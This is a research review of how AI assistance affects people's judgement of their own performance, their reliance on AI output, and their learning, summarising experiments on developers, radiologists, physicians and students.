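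The second study by Fernandes and colleagues supports part of this. Participants' scores were 3.6 points higher with AI and their guesses of their scores were 3.5 points higher, so self-assessment rose along with output. But participants were asked to rate their output, their calibration about it did not get worse, and the study did not measure their understanding.

The first study contains a more direct test of whether people take credit for the AI's work. Before and after the problems, participants guessed how many they could solve without AI. If they had mistaken ChatGPT's performance for their own, the second guess should have been higher, but it was 11.6 both times. They distinguished what they had done with ChatGPT from what they could do alone, at least over 42 minutes in which they had to consult it openly on every problem. They may still have been too optimistic, since Jansen's participants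 averaged 9.5 without AI, but nobody tested these participants without it. Years of daily use could have a different effect, especially on people who edit the AI's work until it feels like their own.

Koch notes that the direct evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks and wants the studies repeated in coding, writing, medicine and ordinary workplaces. He also predicts that people will misjudge their performance less when they have other ways to assess it, such as expertise in the subject or outside feedback. The students who did not notice that they had learned less with AI usually had neither.

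### Believing an answer and being able to prove it

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking about understanding in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, a small study in Germany. They surveyed students and academic staff at one campus three times over about six months. Each time, participants worked on four maths problems of increasing difficulty: a percentage, a right-angled triangle, a probability problem and an optimisation problem with constraints. Those who used ChatGPT on a problem said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

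Participants' accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their answer was correct exceeded the share who were correct by 34.6 percentage points. The share who thought they could prove their answer was 13.8 points lower than the share who believed it, so some participants seem to have noticed that they were trusting a solution they couldn't justify.

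The evidence is thin. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, who were partly different people each time, and with 23 participants a single answer changes the result by more than four percentage points. Only people who had used ChatGPT rated their belief, so the 34.6-point gap may compare slightly different groups. There was no comparison group without AI, and people also overestimate themselves on hard problems without it. The researchers ran no significance tests and call the results exploratory. They asked whether people thought they could prove an answer but didn't ask for the proofs, so the surveys can't show whether people misjudged their understanding.

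### Guessing how much time AI saves

The best-known evidence on experts is about speed. In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

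The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it. For a task that would take an hour without AI, that is like believing they had finished in 48 minutes when they had taken 71. Outside specialists were no more accurate. Economists had predicted a 39% time saving, and machine learning experts 38%.

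The developers knew which tasks were long and which were short. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Like Anna, they ranked things well but got the overall level wrong, and they misjudged the effect of the AI.

The developers could have checked their impressions against the times they reported after each task, which were the times used in the trial. But nobody did the same task twice, so a developer who spent 71 minutes on a bug with AI never saw how long it would have taken without it. Screen recordings also showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter, although Becker and colleagues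 found only mixed evidence that the developers were trading speed for ease.

METR did not find the same slowdown in a second trial, which it began in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that carry out whole tasks by themselves. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less. The margins of error included no effect in both groups, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

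METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One compared doing too much the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. The first trial may have had a milder form of the problem with withheld tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

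So developers are probably now right when they say that AI makes them faster, but nobody knows whether they are right about how much faster. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Both could be accurate, since a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week but wasn't worth a week of work. Some answers were clearly too high, though. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

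METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoided asking anyone to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This compares one model with another, so it can't show how much either helped compared with working without AI. To check developers' beliefs about how much AI helps them, researchers have to measure the same people's speed with and without it and ask them to estimate the difference. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had done both, its own trial from early 2025.

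## Why do people accept AI output without checking it?

People who can't tell which of an AI system's answers are wrong still have to decide which ones to accept. Accepting is a mistake only if the answer is wrong, and rejecting is a mistake only if it is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, set out the four combinations:

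| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| Person rejects | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance can be measured as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

Suppose an AI system suggests a diagnosis for each of 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Dr Shah accepts 76 of the right suggestions and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so her underreliance is 5% and her overreliance is 75%. Dr Cole, who is more sceptical, accepts 60 of the right suggestions and 5 of the wrong ones, so both his rates are 25%. If both doctors find the correct diagnosis whenever they reject a wrong suggestion, Shah gets 81 patients right (76 + 5) and Cole gets 75 (60 + 15). Cole overrelies much less than Shah but makes more mistakes, because he rejects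 10 more wrong suggestions than she does but also 16 more right ones.

The overreliance rate can overstate the problem. It includes errors that nobody in the person's position could have caught, and cases where the person would have given the same wrong answer alone. On a question with four options, someone who ignores the AI and guesses will still match its wrong answer a quarter of the time. Some researchers therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's answer and count how often they switch.

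### Experts and wrong advice

Automation bias, or accepting automated recommendations too readily, affects experts as well as novices. The best-known demonstration is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

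| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms shown with them. Right suggestions helped the readers, which explains part of each group's gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions. No patient's treatment depended on the results, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. Rarer errors would mislead radiologists less often, but radiologists might also be less alert to them.

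Radiologists can also miss what an AI system misses. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. Checking every prompt would not have helped them find these cancers, because the AI had not flagged them.

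People follow bad advice from other people too. In another experiment, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Automation bias may therefore be partly an ordinary tendency to follow advice when unsure.

Language models can mislead physicians in the same way. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked on six written cases and could consult a language model if they chose. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions the model gave one group for three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately, even though every participant had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

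### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using AI for part of a task while continuing to reason about the result. Their three experiments involved 1,372 people, recruited through a university laboratory and online, who solved problems with a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.)

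In the first experiment, 359 people worked on seven such problems, and two-thirds of them could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

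People without AI solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access to ChatGPT solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the 79.8% rate at which people followed wrong answers. The planted errors were ones that people tend to make by themselves, so some of those who "followed" a wrong answer had probably already thought of it. For the same reason, we can't tell how little people thought about the wrong answers from how many they accepted.

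Access to ChatGPT also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not clearly change how well they told good advice from bad. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones. So people can become more selective, though these participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because they received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered.

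### What checking costs

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is not an inevitable result of how people think. People weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it, though often not consciously. In a simple version of this comparison, checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the harm from missing the error, and c is the effort of checking.

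Suppose the epidemiologist thinks that the AI gets one analysis in 20 wrong, that a check would catch four errors out of five, and that a wrong analysis would waste 100 hours of her work. A check is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 hours of her time. She can run the code on simulated data in an afternoon, so that check is worthwhile. Learning the theory behind the weights would take weeks, so it isn't worthwhile if her only aim is to catch an error in this analysis.

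Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with online volunteers, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

On the largest mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve, people who saw the route overrelied less than those who saw only the suggested exit. On the smallest mazes, which were easy to solve, the route made no difference. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help even on large mazes, presumably because following them was too much work. But when the route changed colour after going through a wall, the 15 people who saw it had an average overreliance rate of zero. In another experiment, people overrelied less when a correct answer earned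 them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Mazes are relatively easy to check because anyone can recognise a wall. In expert work, people often need to understand the subject to see that something is wrong. The epidemiologist could study a line for an hour without noticing a badly specified weight that a biostatistician might spot in a minute. People who lack the relevant understanding therefore need more effort to check the output and are less likely to find its errors.

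Sánchez suggests that ease of checking may also explain why results differ between medical trials of AI. AI has improved detection in mammography and colonoscopy, where a doctor can quickly inspect the area it flags. It did not clearly improve physicians' open-ended diagnosis in the one randomised trial that Sánchez found. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

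The reasons workers give for not checking fit the cost-benefit account well. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in various occupations who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 cases of using it and reported thinking critically in 555 (59%). When they hadn't, some said they considered the AI reliable for the task (a low p) or didn't know enough to judge its answer (a low d). Others thought the task was trivial (a low L) or had no time (a high c). One sales representative with a daily quota wrote that they "don't have much room to ponder over the result".

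For each task, participants also rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves from 1 to 5. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, while each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds. General trust in AI had no clear association with critical thinking after the researchers accounted for these ratings.

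These are people's own accounts, so they can't show whether anyone thought critically or accepted a wrong answer. They also can't separate cause from effect. Confidence in AI may lead people to check less, but people who check less also find fewer errors and so have less reason to lose confidence.

Participants usually said that thinking took less effort with AI. Lee and colleagues point out that participants may have done the same thinking with the AI's support, handed it over to the AI, or done less of it. They may also have mistaken less work in general for less critical thinking.

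### When the AI shows its reasoning

Many AI systems now generate intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and show users these steps or a summary. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that showing these steps can encourage people to defer to the system. When the text describes weighing evidence and revising assumptions, it resembles a person reasoning, so users may come to see the system as capable of making judgements for them. To defer to it, they must also believe that it knows better than they do, and machines have long had a reputation for precision and objectivity.

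This is a conceptual argument, and much of the evidence behind it concerns other kinds of explanation. In one study that Lack and colleagues cite, some participants responded to explanations that contradicted known medical facts by saying that "the model must know something I don't". Lack and colleagues also cite dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues that included explanations written by a language model. Lay participants showed more automation bias, and experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence in AI answers.

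Lack and colleagues also object that the displayed steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. This matters more to someone studying how the model works than to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. A person can check a route through a maze, or the steps of a proof, without knowing how the AI found it.

Displayed reasoning could therefore reduce overreliance among people who follow the steps and increase it among people who take the presence of steps as a sign of quality. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to give people the same answers with and without the reasoning and measure both overreliance and underreliance.

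### Rejecting good advice

People who overrate themselves may accept too little AI advice. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 online volunteers answered multiple-choice logic problems, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then answered again. The AI was right on four of every six problems. After the first six, participants guessed how many they had got right.

Those who guessed too high had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who guessed correctly. The difference was larger when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. In those cases, people who guessed too high ended up with the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 58% for those who guessed correctly. They were no better at resisting wrong advice.

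This doesn't prove that overconfidence made them reject good advice. Participants guessed their scores after using the AI, so rejecting good advice could make them count as overconfident by lowering their actual scores. Suppose two people each guess that they got four answers right. One did, but the other got two because he ignored the AI. Only the second counts as overconfident. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking people to assess themselves before showing them any advice.

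He and colleagues also gave some participants a tutorial with feedback on their mistakes. The tutorial made people's guesses about their scores more accurate but did not reliably improve how they used the AI. Among people who had underestimated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. Some of that fall is expected, because people who score higher than they expect on six questions have often been lucky.

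Physicians may reject good advice too. In the trial of open-ended diagnosis, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases, with either their usual resources alone or GPT-4 as well. Sánchez reports median scores of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but they did not test these explanations.

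### When deferring is rational

If an AI system is right more often than a person, and the person can't tell which of its answers are wrong, the person will do best by accepting all of them. In the example with Dr Shah and Dr Cole, someone who accepted every suggestion would have an overreliance rate of 100% but would get 80 patients right, five more than Cole. Overruling the AI helps only if people are right more often than it is in the cases where they overrule it.

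Several of these experiments support this defence of deferring. Participants in He and colleagues' study got 56.9% of the problems right after seeing the AI's advice, but would have got 66.7% by always taking it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who could use ChatGPT got about 51% right overall, compared with 45.8% for those without it, even though ChatGPT was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

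Some philosophers go further and hold that trusting an authority means letting its judgement replace one's own weighing of the evidence, as patients often do with doctors. Lack and colleagues think this is legitimate with AI only if users understand well enough what the system can and cannot do, though users needn't know how it works inside. Doctors, similarly, prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands because clinical trials have shown that they help certain patients. But evidence about one task may not carry over to the next. For example, a model that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may miss rarer diseases.

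It is reasonable for people to defer to an AI system when they have good evidence that it is more accurate than they are at a task. As AI systems improve, people will have less reason to check each answer, and overreliance rates (the share of AI errors that people accept) may rise even as the number of accepted errors falls. For example, a person who catches a quarter of the errors from a system that is wrong 20 times in 100 accepts 15 wrong answers, while a person who catches none from a system that is wrong once in 100 accepts one.

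The epidemiologist could defend her use of the weights in the same way, but she couldn't tell the student why adding blood pressure to the regression wouldn't work.

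## Do people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work?

The epidemiologist has twenty years' experience, but she was a beginner with marginal structural models. Experts are often in this position because they keep encountering new methods, tools and fields. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* distinguishes a person's *stock* of skill, which they can already use, from skill still in *formation*. Which of the two a person has depends on the subject and the time. The epidemiologist draws on her stock when she investigates an outbreak, but she had yet to form the skill of working with weights.

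Psychologists also separate performance, which is how well people do while they practise, from learning, which lasts after practice ends and carries over to new conditions. To measure learning, researchers have to test people after taking the AI away.

### Developers and an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the epidemiologist's situation. Most of the 52 participants were professional or freelance programmers, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming, in which a program works on other jobs while one is waiting.

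Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the whole solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

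People who used AI scored about 50% on the quiz, and those who didn't scored about 67%. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about three-quarters of the AI group. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. AI did not save a significant amount of time, although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four people without it did not.

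The gap was largest on debugging questions, and Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI ran into more errors. In the screen recordings, the typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some of these were only typing mistakes, but others forced people to learn how Trio works. For example, calling an asynchronous function in Python doesn't run it unless the programmer also writes "await". Someone who forgets gets a warning that the function was "never awaited" and has to work out what that means to fix the program. The quiz asked about this. The experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from AI use, so it can't prove that the errors caused the extra learning.

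People used the assistant in very different ways, which Shen and Tamkin sorted into six patterns.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find errors and check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |
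| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Participants chose these patterns themselves, and curious or able programmers may ask more conceptual questions, so the table doesn't show that asking them makes people learn more. Even with the better patterns, people mostly just matched the scores of those without AI. For example, the seven who asked only conceptual questions scored about the same and took about as long. The 86% average comes from only two people.

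The epidemiologist's session looks most like the fifth pattern, since she received code and an explanation together. The three developers who followed that pattern did reasonably well, but they had asked for explanations of things they wanted to know, while she read one that came with the code.

The developers who used AI seem to have noticed that they had learned less. They rated their own learning lower than those without it did. One wrote, "I feel like I got lazy", and another that there were "still a lot of gaps in my understanding". But they answered after the quiz. Like the people who had just failed to explain a zipper, they had fresh evidence of what they didn't know, and they might have rated themselves higher before the quiz.

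The experiment also gave participants little reason to learn. They received a flat fee and might never use Trio again, and Shen and Tamkin told them to finish as fast as they could. A developer who expected to work with the library for a year would probably take more care. But many people learn new tools under a deadline. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents that carry out whole tasks to reduce learning even more, because users don't even need to think about what to ask, but they did not test this.

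### Students who did not notice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school received different kinds of help with maths in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

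The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Some practised with only their textbook and notes. Others used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group used GPT Tutor, whose hidden instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes, and told it to give hints but not the answer. These are the estimated average scores out of 100:

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
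|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. This gap was about five points out of 100, or a fifth of a standard deviation, which is much smaller than the one among the developers. GPT Tutor made no clear difference to exam scores.

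Students most often asked GPT Base, "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it the same question, it was right only 51% of the time, so students may have done badly on the exam because they had learned wrong methods. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tests this and finds that students' scores did not drop clearly more on exam problems where GPT Base tended to reason wrongly about the matching practice problem. The researchers conclude that the main harm came from using the chatbot as a "crutch", since students who copied an answer missed the practice whether or not the answer was right.

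Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students. The trial can't fully separate the effects of these two differences, but if wrong answers caused little of the harm from GPT Base, withholding answers probably explains most of the improvement with GPT Tutor.

Unlike the developers, these students didn't notice any loss. Those who had used GPT Base thought they had learned as much and done as well on the exam as the others. Those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic. It is unclear why the developers judged their own learning more accurately. They may have had a clearer idea of what knowing a library involves, because they had learned many before.

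### Giving up sooner

AI help can also affect how hard people try afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes, with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first two, people solved increasingly hard fraction problems, up to ones like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). In the third, people answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university entrance test.

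One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the correct solutions to the fraction problems, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. They could skip any of them, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

| Last three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
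|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying from the AI. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test everyone took before the AI was available. Scores were still lower after AI help, but the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

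In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final fraction problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because the people who asked for them could have been keener or more able from the start. That was probably true of the people who had the AI but said they never used it, who solved 89%, compared with 77% for people without AI, even though neither group used it. However, the groups had similar scores on the short test at the beginning.

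These adults could already do simple fractions, and they probably didn't forget how in ten minutes. They may have missed the practice that the other group got on the earlier problems, or been less willing to work once the help was gone. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. They tested neither explanation, and they don't know whether the effect lasts even an hour. If it does last, it would matter most for unfamiliar work, where people get stuck more often.

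### Why difficulty can help

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* connects these results to what psychologists call *desirable difficulties*. What people learn often lasts longer when practice requires them to recall things, monitor their own work and correct their mistakes, although this makes practice slower and less pleasant. An AI system that does these things for them makes the task easier, but also takes away some of the practice they would have learned from.

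The epidemiologist could have had such a difficulty if she had first tried an ordinary regression that included blood pressure on her simulated data, where she knew the drug's true effect. The estimate would have come out too small, and she would have had to work out why, then recall that reasoning to answer the student. The AI's page gave her the same reasoning in a paragraph, before she had a problem that needed it.

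Difficulty helps people learn only if they can overcome it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues compared kinds of AI feedback among 329 students. Students who received direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who received only questions to reflect on. Novices often didn't know what to do with the questions. Similarly, someone who doesn't know what an asynchronous function is won't learn much from staring at a "never awaited" warning for an hour.

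The effort of finding and combining information may also help people learn. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) proposes that people who read an AI summary learn less deeply than people who read web pages, because they don't have to put the sources together themselves. Across seven experiments, 10,462 participants learned about a topic by one method or the other and then wrote advice about it.

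According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, people who used chatbots learned less deeply than those who used web search, even in the experiments where both groups saw the same facts. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 people, who didn't know where the resulting advice came from, rated the chatbot users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy.

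This is good evidence that people write worse advice after reading a chatbot's summary. It is weaker evidence about the depth of their knowledge, because it relies on participants' own reports and the text they wrote, not on a test. People who put less effort into learning may also have put less into writing the advice.

### AI help that improved later work

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that AI helped people learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. Half could use any AI tool, and about two-thirds of those did. Everyone then took a short test without AI.

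Students with access to AI scored 63.0% on the first test, compared with 56.3% for those without. On a longer surprise test a week later, the AI group scored 54.6% and the other group 49.5%. Both gaps were 0.27 standard deviations. More students in the AI group cheated on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the first gap. The second gap is harder to explain by cheating. Students who had used AI also wrote clearer and more relevant essays the second time, when they had to write alone.

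AI seems to have helped by changing how students spent their time. Students with AI studied for about as long as the others, but spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. They most often used ChatGPT to explain concepts.

Contractor and Reyes also compared students who worked with the AI with those who had it do the work, mainly by drafting their essays. The second group's essays were at first much better than those of students without AI, but were no better a week later. On the later test, the estimated gains were 0.29 standard deviations for students who worked with the AI and 0.19 for those who had it do the work. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own, and students chose how to use the AI, so the test scores only weakly support the idea that students learn from the AI's explanations but not from having it draft for them.

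Students in this experiment didn't overrate what they had learned from AI. Right after studying, the two groups rated their knowledge almost the same, although the AI group knew more. A week later, the AI group guessed that AI had raised their scores by 3.8 percentage points, close to the actual 5.1. The group without AI guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25.2 points. So people can misjudge AI's effect on their learning in either direction, and those who haven't used it for the task may overestimate it most.

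Other trials have found benefits too. Contractor and Reyes collected estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Two of the larger gains were each 0.41 standard deviations. Lira and colleagues found one in writing cover letters a day later, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues found the other in modifying code a week later.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 participants who practised maths. Those who received solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. Help written by human tutors led to gains that did not differ significantly from those of the ChatGPT group.

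Some of these systems made people do more of the thinking. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes one that revealed one step at a time and encouraged students to try the problem before it showed them the answer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial with 968 adults in which participants practised responding to people with empathy while an AI system evaluated and guided them, but never did the task for them. They improved by almost a standard deviation.

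### What separates harm from benefit

The results fit together better if we compare what the AI could do for people with what the researchers later tested.

| Participants | What the AI could do | What the later test required | Difference from no AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Write and debug the code | Finding bugs, reading code, explaining concepts | −0.74 |
| School students, GPT Base | Solve the practice problems | Solving similar problems | −0.19 |
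| School students, GPT Tutor | Give hints | Solving similar problems | About 0 |
| Online adults, second fractions experiment | Solve the fractions | Solving more fractions | −0.20 |
| Undergraduates | Explain the topic or draft an essay | Answering questions about the topic | +0.27 |

In the experiments that found harm, the AI could do the work that people needed to practise. The undergraduates, by contrast, could hand over the drafting, which the test didn't measure. They could spend the time they saved on reading, which was better preparation for questions about gene editing. By this reasoning, the epidemiologist could safely let AI write her slides, but she shouldn't let it choose which variables to adjust for if she wants to learn to choose them herself.

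Time probably mattered as well. The undergraduates had a fixed period to study, few distractions and a payment that depended on their results, while the developers were trying to finish quickly. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result may not hold outside the laboratory, where many students use AI to finish sooner. If AI makes each hour of study a little more productive but people study for half as long, they will learn less.

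The comparison also depends on what help people get without AI. The school students without AI had just had a lesson on the topic, and the online adults saw the correct solution whenever they got a fraction wrong, so both groups could learn by trying. The maths participants who had no help barely improved, so almost any good explanation would have led to more learning.

Without AI, someone in the epidemiologist's position might have run an ordinary regression or sent the data to a statistician, and learned nothing about weights. All the developers had to use Trio, so the experiment didn't test how much people learn when they take on unfamiliar work only because AI makes it possible. They may learn less from each project than they would have by struggling through it, but still end up knowing more because they attempt more projects.

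More obvious explanations for the mixed results have little support so far. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant differences by discipline, length of teaching or model version. But researchers haven't proved that the division of thinking between person and AI is the cause. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that experiments have randomly assigned people to different tools, but never to different amounts of thinking. The tool doesn't determine how much a student thinks, because a student given hints can read them passively and one given a full solution can check it line by line.

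### Over months and years

Most of these experiments lasted less than a day. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a longer one, in which Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

The same paper describes data from an online learning platform with 3.2 million interactions. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. Other things also changed in those years, but few seem likely to have pushed the two scores in opposite directions.

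Evidence from one workplace is more encouraging. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer-service workers who answered chats with the help of an AI assistant. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, reports that when the assistant broke down, these workers still handled chats faster than they had before they first used it. They seem to have kept some of what they learned. The suggested replies also serve as examples, and a worker who sees the same complaint every week can remember what to say. The epidemiologist can't reuse the explanation of her weights in the same way, because the next study will raise different questions.

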